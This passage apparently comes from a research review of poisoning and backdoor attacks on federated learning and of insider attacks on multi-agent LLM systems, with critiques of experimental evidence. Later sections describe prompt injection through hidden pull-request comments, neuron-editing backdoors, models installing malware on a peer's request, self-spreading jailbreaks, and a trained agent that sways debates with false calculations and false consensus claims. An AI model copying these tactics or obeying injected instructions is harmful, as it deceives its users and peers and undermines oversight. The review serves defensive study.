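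If C disconnects, A and B's messages add up to 46 instead of 3, because the masks they share with C haven't cancelled. To prepare for this, the clients give one another pieces of the secrets that generate their masks. The server can then remove C's masks if enough of the other clients supply their pieces of C's secrets.

Fake clients can also break this protection. If an attacker working with the server controlled B and C, the attacker could subtract their updates, 1 and 47, from the sum and learn A's update. Secure aggregation, like the robust rules, therefore works only if the number of malicious clients is limited.

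Some defences still work when the server sees only the sum of clients' updates. The server can clip or add noise to the shared model, or fine-tune it after training. Ensemble voting also works, because the server needs only the sum for each set of clients. But if each set contained two hospitals, either could subtract its own update from the sum and learn the other's. Larger sets give more privacy but weaken the certificates.

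In Zhao and colleagues' compromise, clients form groups of three, which change over time, and the server checks how each group's combined update affects the model's performance. If one of nine hospitals were malicious, its group would get a bad mark every round, but each honest hospital would be in that group only about a quarter of the time. After 20 rounds, the malicious hospital would have 20 bad marks and a typical honest one about five. The researchers report finding over 95% of malicious clients while wrongly accusing at most 5% of honest ones. However, they assume that malicious clients send harmful updates in every round. A client that planted a backdoor without lowering ordinary performance would get no bad marks.

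### Proving that a hidden update is small

Clients can also prove facts about updates that the server can't read. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A proof of a false statement must have a negligible chance of passing (*VFEFL*, 2025).

The most useful statement to prove is that an update is no longer than some limit, because this makes norm clipping possible when the server can't clip updates itself. Suppose the limit is 6 and the update is (3, 4). The client first sends a commitment to the update, which hides it from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The squared limit minus the squared length is 36 − 9 − 16 = 11, or 1011 in binary. The client also commits to these four digits. It then proves that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1)=0$, and so must be 0 or 1, and that together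 the digits represent the difference. For an update of (30, 40), the difference would be −2,464, which binary digits can't represent because it is negative.

The client also has to prove that each entry lies within a permitted range. Otherwise it could exploit the wrap-around, because $10^2$ counts as zero on the clock with 100 positions.

These proofs used to be resource-intensive or fragile. The table follows a comparison in *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025). In the table, $\ell$ is the number of model weights and $n$ is the number of clients. Growth rates leave out constant factors.

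| System | Growth of each client's computation | Message rounds | Finishes if clients cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | $\ell n^2$ | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | $\ell \log n$ | 6 | No |
| ACORN-robust | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients | Yes |
| Armadillo | $\ell$ plus the size of a small committee | 3 | Yes |

EIFFeL's factor of $n^2$ is 100 for ten hospitals, which may be acceptable, but a million for 1,000 phones. RoFL has much less overhead but has to abandon the round when it detects cheating, so one malicious client could block training indefinitely. Each extra round adds delay because the server has to wait for slow clients.

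Armadillo saves rounds by working in two layers. Clients encrypt their updates so that the server can add them up while they are still encrypted. A second, much smaller secure aggregation adds up the keys, and the combined key decrypts only the sum. Clients prove that they did both steps correctly and that their updates are within the limits. This takes about 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN-robust, but Ma and colleagues report that it computes a sum up to 8.9 times faster. Their settings allow for at most 5% malicious clients and 5% dropouts, and the privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol.

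Under these conditions, malicious clients can influence the result only by choosing updates within the permitted range. That stops model replacement in a single round, but most attacks that hide within honest variation would still pass. The limit also applies to each client separately. With 100 clients and a limit of 2, an attacker with one client can move the average by 0.02 per round, and an attacker with 30 fake clients can move it by 0.6.

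*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the server prove that it compared the updates, excluded the inconsistent ones and averaged the rest correctly, without revealing the updates or how many it rejected. Outsiders can then check that the server didn't cheat, but a malicious update close enough to the others still gets through. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a client can also prove that it carried out a training step correctly. In practice, designers keep what clients must prove simple, to limit the burden on them.

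### Proving that the agreed training ran

Hardware attestation offers another way to show that training was correct. The client runs the training program in a protected area of its processor, where the rest of the machine can't alter it. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip. The server then compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. The Sentinel system also records how the program ran.

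If the hardware is sound, attestation shows more than a norm proof does. The agreed program can clip and mask the update itself, so the client can't submit an invented update, even one of ordinary length. If the server accepts only one client per chip, an attacker also needs a separate device for each fake client. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and have suitable hardware, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and runs on ordinary machines.

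Neither attestation nor a norm proof shows that the training data is genuine. Nor does a proof of a correct training step, which shows only that the update was computed from some dataset.

The remaining risk can be large. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the malicious clients that weakened a language model's refusals followed the prescribed training exactly, so they would have passed attestation. They would probably have passed a norm proof too, since ordinary training on harmful conversations needn't produce an unusually large update.

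## How much of the risk remains in deployed systems

In most experiments so far, the attacker controlled between 1% and 50% of the clients. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could control that many clients in a real system. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which had two Google employees among its four authors, made the first full case that research had exaggerated the danger. It covered only untargeted attacks, so its conclusions don't apply to backdoors.

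### How many clients could an attacker control?

Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. Some attack papers assume that the attacker controls 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could plausibly control up to 0.1% of clients if it only corrupts their data, and up to 0.01% if it falsifies updates, because that requires breaking into each phone's software.

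Their argument is mainly about cost. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and disable their protections, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one by exploiting a flaw in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with such a network could earn money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. A rogue employee at the app's developer might reach more phones, but could probably also take over the server, which is a different threat.

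The two percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. The percentage an attacker could realistically control also depends on the size of the system, because the attacker pays per phone. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before engineering costs, which a government could afford. For an app with 1,000 participating phones, 10% would cost $2,500. The estimates may be reasonable for Gboard, but they are of little use for judging small systems.

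### Tests with fewer malicious phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares in simulations. The table shows the accuracy they report with plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
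| Customer purchases | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. The model poisoning figures for the other two datasets are also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client and 0.01% of 5,000 is half a client.

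The paper concludes that even plain averaging is "highly robust" on phones. This seems surprising, because a single client can set an average to any value, and the attacker in these tests multiplied its update by as much as $10^{20}$. Part of the explanation is that the server rarely selected a malicious client. On FEMNIST, the malicious 0.01% is three or four clients, so with 50 clients selected per round, one of them would take part in about one round in 200.

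The rest of the explanation is that the researchers recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Over the 500 rounds on FEMNIST, there was roughly a 90% chance that the server would select a malicious client at least once, and according to the paper, one selection stops any further learning. The recorded figure would still include the accuracy the model had reached before that. An operator who noticed the damage could return to an earlier version of the model, but the training would have failed.

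Larger rounds are more likely to include a malicious client. Production systems may select up to 5,000 phones per round, and if 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 39% of rounds of that size would include at least one.

The results with simple defences are more convincing. When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point at the shares of malicious clients the researchers consider plausible. In most settings the loss stayed below one point even with 1% malicious clients. The researchers also ran model poisoning with 0.1% malicious clients for 5,000 rounds to see whether small effects would accumulate. The attack had no effect against Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5% against norm clipping.

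Clipping also takes little computation because it only measures the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 phones. Some stronger defences greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, Krum reached 46.9% and the certified defence CRFL 64.1%, compared with 86.6% for clipping. So clipping looks like a sensible choice for a very large phone system worried about general sabotage. Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend limiting how many examples each client can train on, since their data poisoning attacks on averaging and clipping used large amounts of mislabelled data.

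### Organisations bound by contract

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when the clients are hospitals or banks, because contracts bind these clients and professionals maintain their software. To falsify updates, an organisation would have to risk breach of contract, or an intruder would have to break in and stay for many training rounds. They point out that large data breaches have usually been brief, and that the intruders only stole information.

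The experiment with 50 organisations tested only data poisoning by dishonest patients or customers, who gave mislabelled data to some of the organisations. The attacks had negligible effect, even with plain averaging and with the dishonest users concentrated in a few organisations. This is useful evidence about dishonest patients, but the experiment didn't test what happens if a hospital itself is malicious.

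Contracts also reduce the risk less than they seem to. A contract deters a hospital only if the other participants are likely to discover misconduct and trace it to its source, and secure aggregation can make tracing impossible. A contract does little to deter an intruder, or an employee who expects not to be caught. Some attacks also require only brief participation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor through a single update when the server used plain averaging.

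Mouri and colleagues think federated learning is less secure than people believe, but they agree that coordinated attacks on organisations are unrealistic, because the attacker would have to breach several well-guarded networks. However, one compromised hospital in a group of ten is already 10% of the clients, so an attack there needs no coordination.

### Weak tests of defences and faulty tests of attacks

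Unrealistic experiments can also make defences look better than they are. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences. Close to half gave all clients similar data. Almost 40% tested only crude attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. About 40% used slow training methods, in which each client takes only one step per round. Slow training gives attackers more rounds to do damage, which can make a new defence seem more necessary than it is.

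The measured damage from an attack depends heavily on the dataset. With 20% malicious clients, a strong attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, which many of these papers use. Accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. Researchers who tested the trimmed mean only on MNIST would wrongly conclude that it nearly stops such attacks.

Khan and colleagues also retested FedRecover, which tries to repair a poisoned model without fully retraining it. The server stores every update from the original training. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it replays the training without them, estimating most of the honest clients' updates and requesting real ones only occasionally. The repaired model reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, one point below the best achievable. It fell short of the best achievable by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 points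 on CIFAR-10.

FedRecover did worse when the server misidentified clients. When the server missed half the malicious clients and removed half the honest ones, accuracy on FEMNIST was 59%, only 2 points above the poisoned model's. FedRecover worked well when the server asked for real updates every third round, but this required 85 rounds of real updates, and retraining from scratch with honest clients did as well in the same number of rounds.

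*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that attack papers can have similar faults, such as testing an attack only on a small group of organisations and not on phones. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in the published code for several backdoor attacks. The code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. The code for another, Neurotoxin, tested the backdoor on the same data that the attacker had used to train it, so the attack's reported success may be too high.

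A later version of *BackFed* reports that several popular attacks have limited success under standard conditions. Most backdoor attacks also need so much extra computation that a server with a strict deadline might exclude the attackers. This is an obstacle on phones, but less of one for hospitals if the server can wait.

### What the platforms offer

Operators usually build on existing software, so the defences in that software matter. Chen and colleagues list the features of 14 federated learning platforms in a table, grouped by whether the platforms support real deployments or only simulations. Only three of the 14 include a robust aggregation rule.

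| Use | Robust rule listed | No robust rule listed |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployments | IBM FL, FederatedScope (Alibaba) | FATE (WeBank), MindSpore Federated (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedML |
| Simulations only | Flower | TensorFlow Federated (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib |

IBM FL offers Krum, and the other two offer Krum and Bulyan. We can't infer from this how many real systems use a defence, because an operator may leave Krum switched off or add clipping to a platform that doesn't list it. Still, the pattern is consistent with what Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021, that real applications used only plain averaging.

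Operators may find it harder to inspect individual updates than Chen and colleagues suggest. The researchers argue that attackers can't rely on secure aggregation to hide enlarged updates, since more than half of the nine industrial platforms don't list it. But seven of the nine list at least one of secure aggregation, encryption that allows computation on hidden data, and other methods for computing jointly on private data. The alternatives to secure aggregation can also prevent the server from reading individual updates.

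### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

Chen and colleagues then test six backdoor attacks in what they call a practical setting. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server selects ten clients at random each round. Clients differ in their data, computing power and connections, so some train less than others or fail to deliver their updates. The server uses plain averaging with no defence, and attackers are not supposed to enlarge their updates. The researchers measure the average attack success rate over the last tenth of training and how much it fluctuates, because a backdoor may work in one round and fail in the next.

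Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data:

- On hospital discharge records from Texas, edge-case backdoors remained effective, but the distributed backdoor attack, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse at every share of malicious clients.
- On customer purchases, the distributed attack reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed. Model replacement mostly failed.
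- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

More malicious clients didn't always produce a stronger backdoor. Success rates also fluctuated widely on the two image and two tabular datasets, which makes an attack less reliable. But the fluctuation is only partly reassuring, because the operator can't measure the backdoor and might release the model when the backdoor is strong.

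Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks partly to random selection and the small number of malicious clients. Their experiment doesn't isolate these causes, because the ideal and practical settings, as the paper defines them, differ only in how much the clients' data, devices and connections vary. It is also unclear how they ran model replacement, since they exclude enlarged updates from the practical setting but mention scaling factors among the details they leave out of the paper.

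The paper is a preprint with an author's drafting note and empty citation brackets still in the text. It describes untargeted attacks in its methods but omits their results as incomplete, and it presents the backdoor results in graphs and prose without a table of numbers. The experiments are simulations, although the title refers to federated learning "in the wild". They support the claim that ideal conditions can exaggerate how well an attack works, but they don't measure the risk in any deployed system.

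This practical setting still favours the attacker far more than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible. With 100 clients, even one malicious client is 1% of the total, which is ten times their limit for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for model poisoning.

### How often would the server select an attacker?

Chen and colleagues' two calculations for a server that selects ten of 100 clients per round make attacks seem harder than they need be.

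They calculate that an attacker needs 71 malicious clients for a 99% chance of getting at least four places in a round, but this assumes that the server can pick the same client twice. It can't, so the correct number is 69. The more important problem is that an attacker rarely needs four places in almost every round. With ten malicious clients, the server would select at least four of them in about 0.8% of rounds, or about 16 of the 2,000 rounds that Chen and colleagues use for images.

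Their 0.001% chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds is correct for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

The chance that five given consecutive rounds all include a malicious client is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Training lasts much longer than five rounds, so the attacker gets many opportunities. In 500 rounds, the expected number of separate runs of five or more such rounds is about 22.

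A malicious client doesn't need to take part in consecutive rounds either. A single malicious client among 100 would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds. Neves planted backdoors with a client that the server selected in only about 15 of 1,000 rounds. Neither calculation matters for ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

### Small systems, fake clients and backdoors

Khan and colleagues accept that very large systems such as Gboard are less vulnerable because an effective attack costs so much. They add that many small and medium-sized applications use public federated learning software, and that attackers can poison these applications effectively, for instance by taking over the network connections between clients and server. This seems right, since an attack on 1,000 phones costs far less than one on a billion. Operators of smaller applications are also less likely to have a security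 team that could add defences the software lacks.

Fake clients could make an attack even cheaper. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep them out, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its admission checks before it deploys federated learning. This is good advice, but their limits of 0.1% and 0.01% hold only if those checks work. In Cao and Gong's experiment, ten fake clients alongside 1,000 genuine ones ruined a model trained with plain averaging.

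Mouri and colleagues expect admission checks to catch many fake clients, and consider malware on real phones a more realistic route. In their scenario, a malicious app infects many phones, detects when each one takes part in training and alters its update. The infected phones would pass as genuine clients. Malware has spread widely before, but this doesn't show that it could infect 20% of clients, the share Mouri and colleagues used in their main comparison.

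Backdoors are the largest gap in the reassuring evidence. To make a keyboard worse for everybody, a competitor has to overcome the updates of millions of honest users throughout training. An attacker who plants a backdoor with a rare trigger faces much less opposition from those updates, and may need the backdoor to work only once. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their finding that clipping protects production systems therefore applies only to general sabotage, and the evidence on clipping against backdoors is mixed.

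### Have such attacks happened?

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues cite an attack on a deployed federated learning system, although both papers are about the risk in practice. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on Gboard. They compare it with real malware such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, but that malware did not target federated learning.

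The lack of cited cases is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reached 80% accuracy might never learn that it could have reached 85%. A successful backdoor would be even harder to notice. Companies also have little reason to publish an attack they discover. There may have been few attacks because criminals have easier ways to make money from hijacked phones, but the published evidence is also consistent with attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

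## What agents do with messages from malicious peers

Insiders can also attack groups of language-model agents, whose members send one another text instead of model updates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of a task over many steps, carries out plans, and acts by using tools or messaging other agents. A tool is any program the agent can call, such as a web browser, a database search or a command-line terminal.

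In an agent network, several agents exchange messages and act on them. The operator usually gives each agent a role through its system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before anything else. In a hospital, one agent might read referral letters, another might look up the patient's earlier scans, and a third might book appointments. Agents can pass work along a chain or write to a shared memory that all of them read. In a multi-agent debate, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and arguments, and may change its own answer. After a few rounds, the agents' final answer is chosen by majority vote.

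The language model receives the operator's instructions, the task documents and messages from peers (the other admitted agents) as text in the same context, which is everything the model processes at one time. This arrangement does not force the model to treat a peer's message as information to check rather than an order to follow.

### How an admitted agent becomes an insider

The agent's owner may be hostile. If four hospitals each supply an agent to a joint panel on difficult X-rays, one hospital can instruct its agent to argue for wrong diagnoses, and the others will see only the agent's messages. A hostile developer can also publish a harmful agent as a useful tool for other people to install. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, point out that the developer can build the agent on whichever model is easiest to mislead and write a system prompt that encourages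 unsafe behaviour.

An agent with an honest owner can become an insider by reading text that somebody else wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a case in Microsoft's service for managing software projects. Programmers who propose a code change write a description of it, which can contain comments that the web page doesn't display. Human reviewers don't see these comments, but an agent helping with the review receives them.

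The security firm Manifold used such a comment to make a reviewer's agent start a process in a different project, read a confidential page and post the contents where the attacker could see them. The attacker had no access to that page, but the agent had the reviewer's permissions, which allowed every step. Manifold demonstrated the attack on its own copy of the software with two coding agents. The attack works only if the reviewer has wider access than the attacker and the agent can use its tools without asking for approval each time.

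The agent's model may also contain a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents, so if a web page tricks a recorded agent into a harmful action, that action can become a training example.

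An attacker with access to the stored weights can plant a backdoor in a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a way to do this by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and changed them to recognise a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. The agent then runs this command with whatever permissions it has. In one example, the trigger was a change of date. The edited model behaved normally in standard safety tests. An attacker could get access to the weights through a compromised account or storage system, but Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique.

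Operators can find such edits by comparing the weights with the original model's, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while the backdoor changes a few by a lot. Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can spot the edits when asked to look for them. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would work against an attacker who tries to evade it. The objection is fair, and it is strongest when the operator doesn't have the original weights to compare.

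In an agent network, a message from a peer could contain the trigger for another agent's backdoor. That agent's owner may be honest and not know the backdoor exists.

### The same harmful request by three routes

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether models are more willing to carry out a harmful request when another agent sends it. They built agents on 18 models, in versions from July 2025 or earlier, and tried to make each agent install malware on a test computer. The request reached the model by one of three routes:

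- A user sent it directly to an agent that could run commands in a terminal.
- The researchers hid it in a document, which the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question from an innocent user.
- One agent read the hidden request in a document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal.

All 18 models complied with the request from a peer, 17 with the direct request and 15 with the hidden one. The 15 that complied with the hidden request also complied with the other two.

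| Model | Direct request | Hidden in a document | Passed on by a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | Did not comply | Complied |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Complied | Did not comply | Complied |
| Llama 4 | Did not comply | Did not comply | Complied |
| The other 15 | Complied | Complied | Complied |

An earlier version of the paper reported that 82.4% of models complied with the peer, while the latest, from May 2026, reports 100%. The researchers tried six versions of the request up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the attack worked every time. A model that complied with one request in ten would have an 85% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 independent attempts.

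The results for individual versions of the request are more informative. The most effective version succeeded 78% of the time when hidden in a document and 100% when a peer passed it on, so the difference between these two routes seems real. The difference between a peer's request and a direct one is only one model, because nearly all the models had already complied with the direct request.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat their peers as inherently trustworthy. They say their design isolates trust between agents, but at least two other things changed. The second agent's only role was to execute the instructions it received and return the output, so it may have complied for that reason. The wording also differed, since the direct and hidden requests surrounded the command with urgent or manipulative language, while the first agent passed on the command alone. Some models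 may have refused because that language made the request look suspicious. Separating these explanations would have required a person to send the bare command to the same second agent.

A follow-up with three of the models also suggests that trust in peers is not the whole explanation. When the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds, all three models still complied with direct and hidden requests by adding the harmful command to the address. But none complied when the request came from a peer. The second agent picked out the address, which was all the tool needed, and ignored the rest. With a file-search tool that can also launch other programs, all three complied with the peer again. The effect of a peer's message therefore depends heavily on the receiving agent's tools.

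Even when models recognised an attack, they didn't always refuse. In the direct tests, five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway. The researchers deliberately used simple system prompts, such as one asking the agent to complete tasks "efficiently and securely", to test the models' own safeguards. A carefully designed product might do better, and newer models might respond differently. Still, the second agent ran the command without any manipulation aimed at it, and the user received a correct answer to the original question, with no sign of the attack in it.

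### Instructions that copy themselves

In these tests, a harmful instruction moved from a document to one agent and then to another. If it also told each recipient to pass it on, it could keep spreading. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) made this idea well known. It reported that a single image could jailbreak up to a million simulated agents, overriding their safety training. The agents could process images as well as text, and they passed the image on when they talked to one another.

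The spread was exponential. For example, if every affected agent passes an image to one unaffected agent per round, one affected agent becomes two, then four, and more than a million after 20 rounds. In a real network, the spread would slow as agents met more agents that were already affected, or if some agents deleted or ignored the image. A million simulated agents that all run the same model are also an easy target, because an image that works on one will probably work on the rest.

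More recently, *Prompt Infection* (Lee, Tiwari and Miranda, 2026) showed similar spread with text alone, using malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent. According to Lupinacci and colleagues' summary, the possible harms include stolen data and fraud, and more capable models carried out the attack more effectively. Labelling messages from other agents helped but was not enough on its own. Lupinacci and colleagues add that the spread depended partly on the agents' contact with their environment, which makes it harder to tell how much the messages between them contributed.

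There is less evidence about spread in real systems. One of the three "production incidents" Chu lists is a compromised agent that spreads malicious intent through a company's whole network, but Chu describes this as something that can happen and gives no details of a particular case.

### An insider that prevents agreement

An insider can also do harm without getting any agent to run a command. If the agents must reach a joint decision, the insider can keep them from agreeing or persuade them to accept the wrong answer.

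Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, studied the first of these with a game. Three honest agents and one insider, all running on GPT-4o, start at random whole-number positions between 0 and 20. In each round, every agent sees the others' positions and messages, sends a short message and chooses its next position. The honest agents succeed if all three reach the same position within ten rounds, regardless of the insider's position. The researchers instructed each honest agent to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and played 50 games with each of the ten possible mixes.

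When an extra neutral agent took the insider's place, the honest agents agreed in 95% of games. This fell to 86% when the researchers simply instructed the fourth agent to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They also trained an insider by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. The insider practised against a small network that predicted honest agents' moves, based on 1,000 recorded games. With this insider, agreement fell to 83%.

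The experiment is good evidence that a single insider can disrupt the game, but weak evidence that training makes the insider more effective. With 500 games per condition, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The trained insider did more damage than the instructed one in only five of the ten mixes. In one mix, with two stubborn agents and one neutral agent, the honest agents agreed more often with either insider present than without one. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary.

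The trained insider chose only a position, which the program inserted into a prepared message. The insider therefore couldn't adapt its arguments to what the other agents had written.

### An insider that wins the argument

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), from the same group, removed this restriction by training an insider to write its own messages. The insider faced three honest agents in both the position game and a debate. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, and the insider ran on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

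In the position game, the honest agents agreed in 45.8% of games without an attack and 14.0% with the trained insider. They often failed to agree even without an attack, so the drop is less dramatic than it would be in a system that normally works. Crude attacks also did considerable damage, reducing agreement to 30.4% when the insider announced random positions and 24.4% when it always went to the end of the line furthest from the others. Agreement was 23.2% with a version of the trained insider that learned only which position to take, so learning to write the messages as well made a substantial difference.

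Ju and colleagues ran debates on 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions. They ran each question three times, and each debate lasted three rounds. For every question, they assigned the insider a wrong option, which it always gave as its answer and defended with an argument. The honest agents answered correctly 68.9% of the time without an attack and 25.4% of the time with the insider.

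Only the honest agents' votes counted, so the insider could affect the result only by persuading them. The accuracy of the majority vote fell from 69.1% to 25.6%, almost as much as the accuracy of the individual answers.

The researchers had instructed one of the three honest agents to be suggestible. This could make the attack look stronger than it is, but it can't explain most of the effect. If that agent had always answered wrongly and the two neutral agents had been unaffected, accuracy would still have been about 46%, so the insider must have changed many of the neutral agents' answers too.

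#### How the insider learned to persuade

Ju and colleagues first trained a small language model, which they call a world model, to imitate the honest agents. It learned from about 3,000 recorded debates to write the message and answer that an honest agent would give next. The insider could then practise against it without constantly using the real system.

The researchers first trained the insider to prefer messages that the stand-in predicted would work. They then improved it through reinforcement learning in simulated debates, rewarding it when the simulated majority chose its wrong option. Finally, they refined it with about 3,000 debates against the real honest agents. The strongest earlier attack they tested used about 52,000 debates with real agents.

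During an actual debate, the insider drafts several messages and uses the stand-in to estimate how the honest agents would respond to each. It sends the one with the highest score

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\left(p_1 + p_2 + p_3\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that honest agent $i$ will choose the insider's wrong option in the next round. If the estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one draft and 0.4 each for another, the insider sends the first, because its score is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

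The stand-in was accurate enough for this to work. From the second round on, it predicted an honest agent's answer correctly 82.7% of the time. There was little room for improvement, because running the honest agent's own model a second time reproduced the original answer only 84.7% of the time. Prediction was hardest when an agent changed its answer. The stand-in was right in 65.5% of those cases, compared with 45% to 46% for simpler models that used only the agents' earlier answers. The agents' messages therefore helped predict which agents would change their answers.

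Training the insider lowered accuracy more than selecting among its drafts did. An untrained model that argued for the wrong option lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 61.0%, or to 55.2% with selection among its drafts. The trained insider lowered it to 31.9% without selection and 25.4% with it. The strongest earlier attack lowered it to 42.8%.

The insider learned to present calculations that seemed to lead to the wrong option, state its answer confidently and claim that the group had already agreed on it. Another language model read each debate and tried to identify the insider, but succeeded in only 13.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for the strongest earlier attack. It also accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no insider.

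#### What the insider needs to know

The insider knew how many agents there were, who could message whom, and the rules of the debate. It also had recordings of earlier debates and the honest agents' system prompts, but couldn't see their weights. A genuine member of the network would have most of this information. Knowing the system prompts is a stronger assumption, since a hospital could keep its agent's instructions secret. But when Ju and colleagues reworded the honest agents' prompts, the attack worked nearly as well, so the insider doesn't seem to need the exact wording.

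The attack also worked on four other sets of questions. In the position game, it still worked when the researchers increased the number of honest agents to eight and allowed 50 rounds. Its success depended more on which model the honest agents used. When the researchers tested six other models as honest agents in that game, the trained insider was the strongest attacker against four of them and had no effect on Gemma-3-12B.

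The insider's place in the network also mattered. The attack did the most damage when the insider could message every honest agent, and less when it could message two. It failed when the insider could message only one, whether the insider was at the end of a chain or at the edge of a network with a stubborn central agent. This result is more encouraging than *Agent Smith*'s, because persuasion through ordinary arguments apparently weakens as it passes from one agent to the next.

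All of these agents ran on fairly small models in systems built for the experiment. Larger models may be harder to persuade, but a larger insider may also argue better, so it isn't clear which side would benefit. The agents also had no tools. If a question has a checkable answer, an agent that could look up a fact or run a calculation would have some protection against a false argument. Many real decisions have no answer that an agent can check this way, and we can learn little from exam questions about how agents would handle such decisions.

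### Filtering messages and training agents to resist

Ju and colleagues tested three existing defences that filter what an honest agent receives. W-MSR filters messages by the agents' numerical positions or answers, much as a trimmed mean discards extreme updates. CP-WBFT restricts communication according to the agents' confidence, and SAC filters messages by meaning.

They also tried adversarial training, in which the honest agents learn from attacks. They ran the insider against the honest agents and collected the situations in which it tried to persuade them. For each situation, they generated several replies and labelled each one "consistent" if it gave the same answer the agent had given in the same debate without an attack, and "swayed" if it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model to prefer the consistent replies, using direct preference optimisation, as in the FedDetox experiment.

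| Defence | Agreement in the game, no attack | Agreement, with insider | Debate accuracy, no attack | Debate accuracy, with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | Not applicable | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
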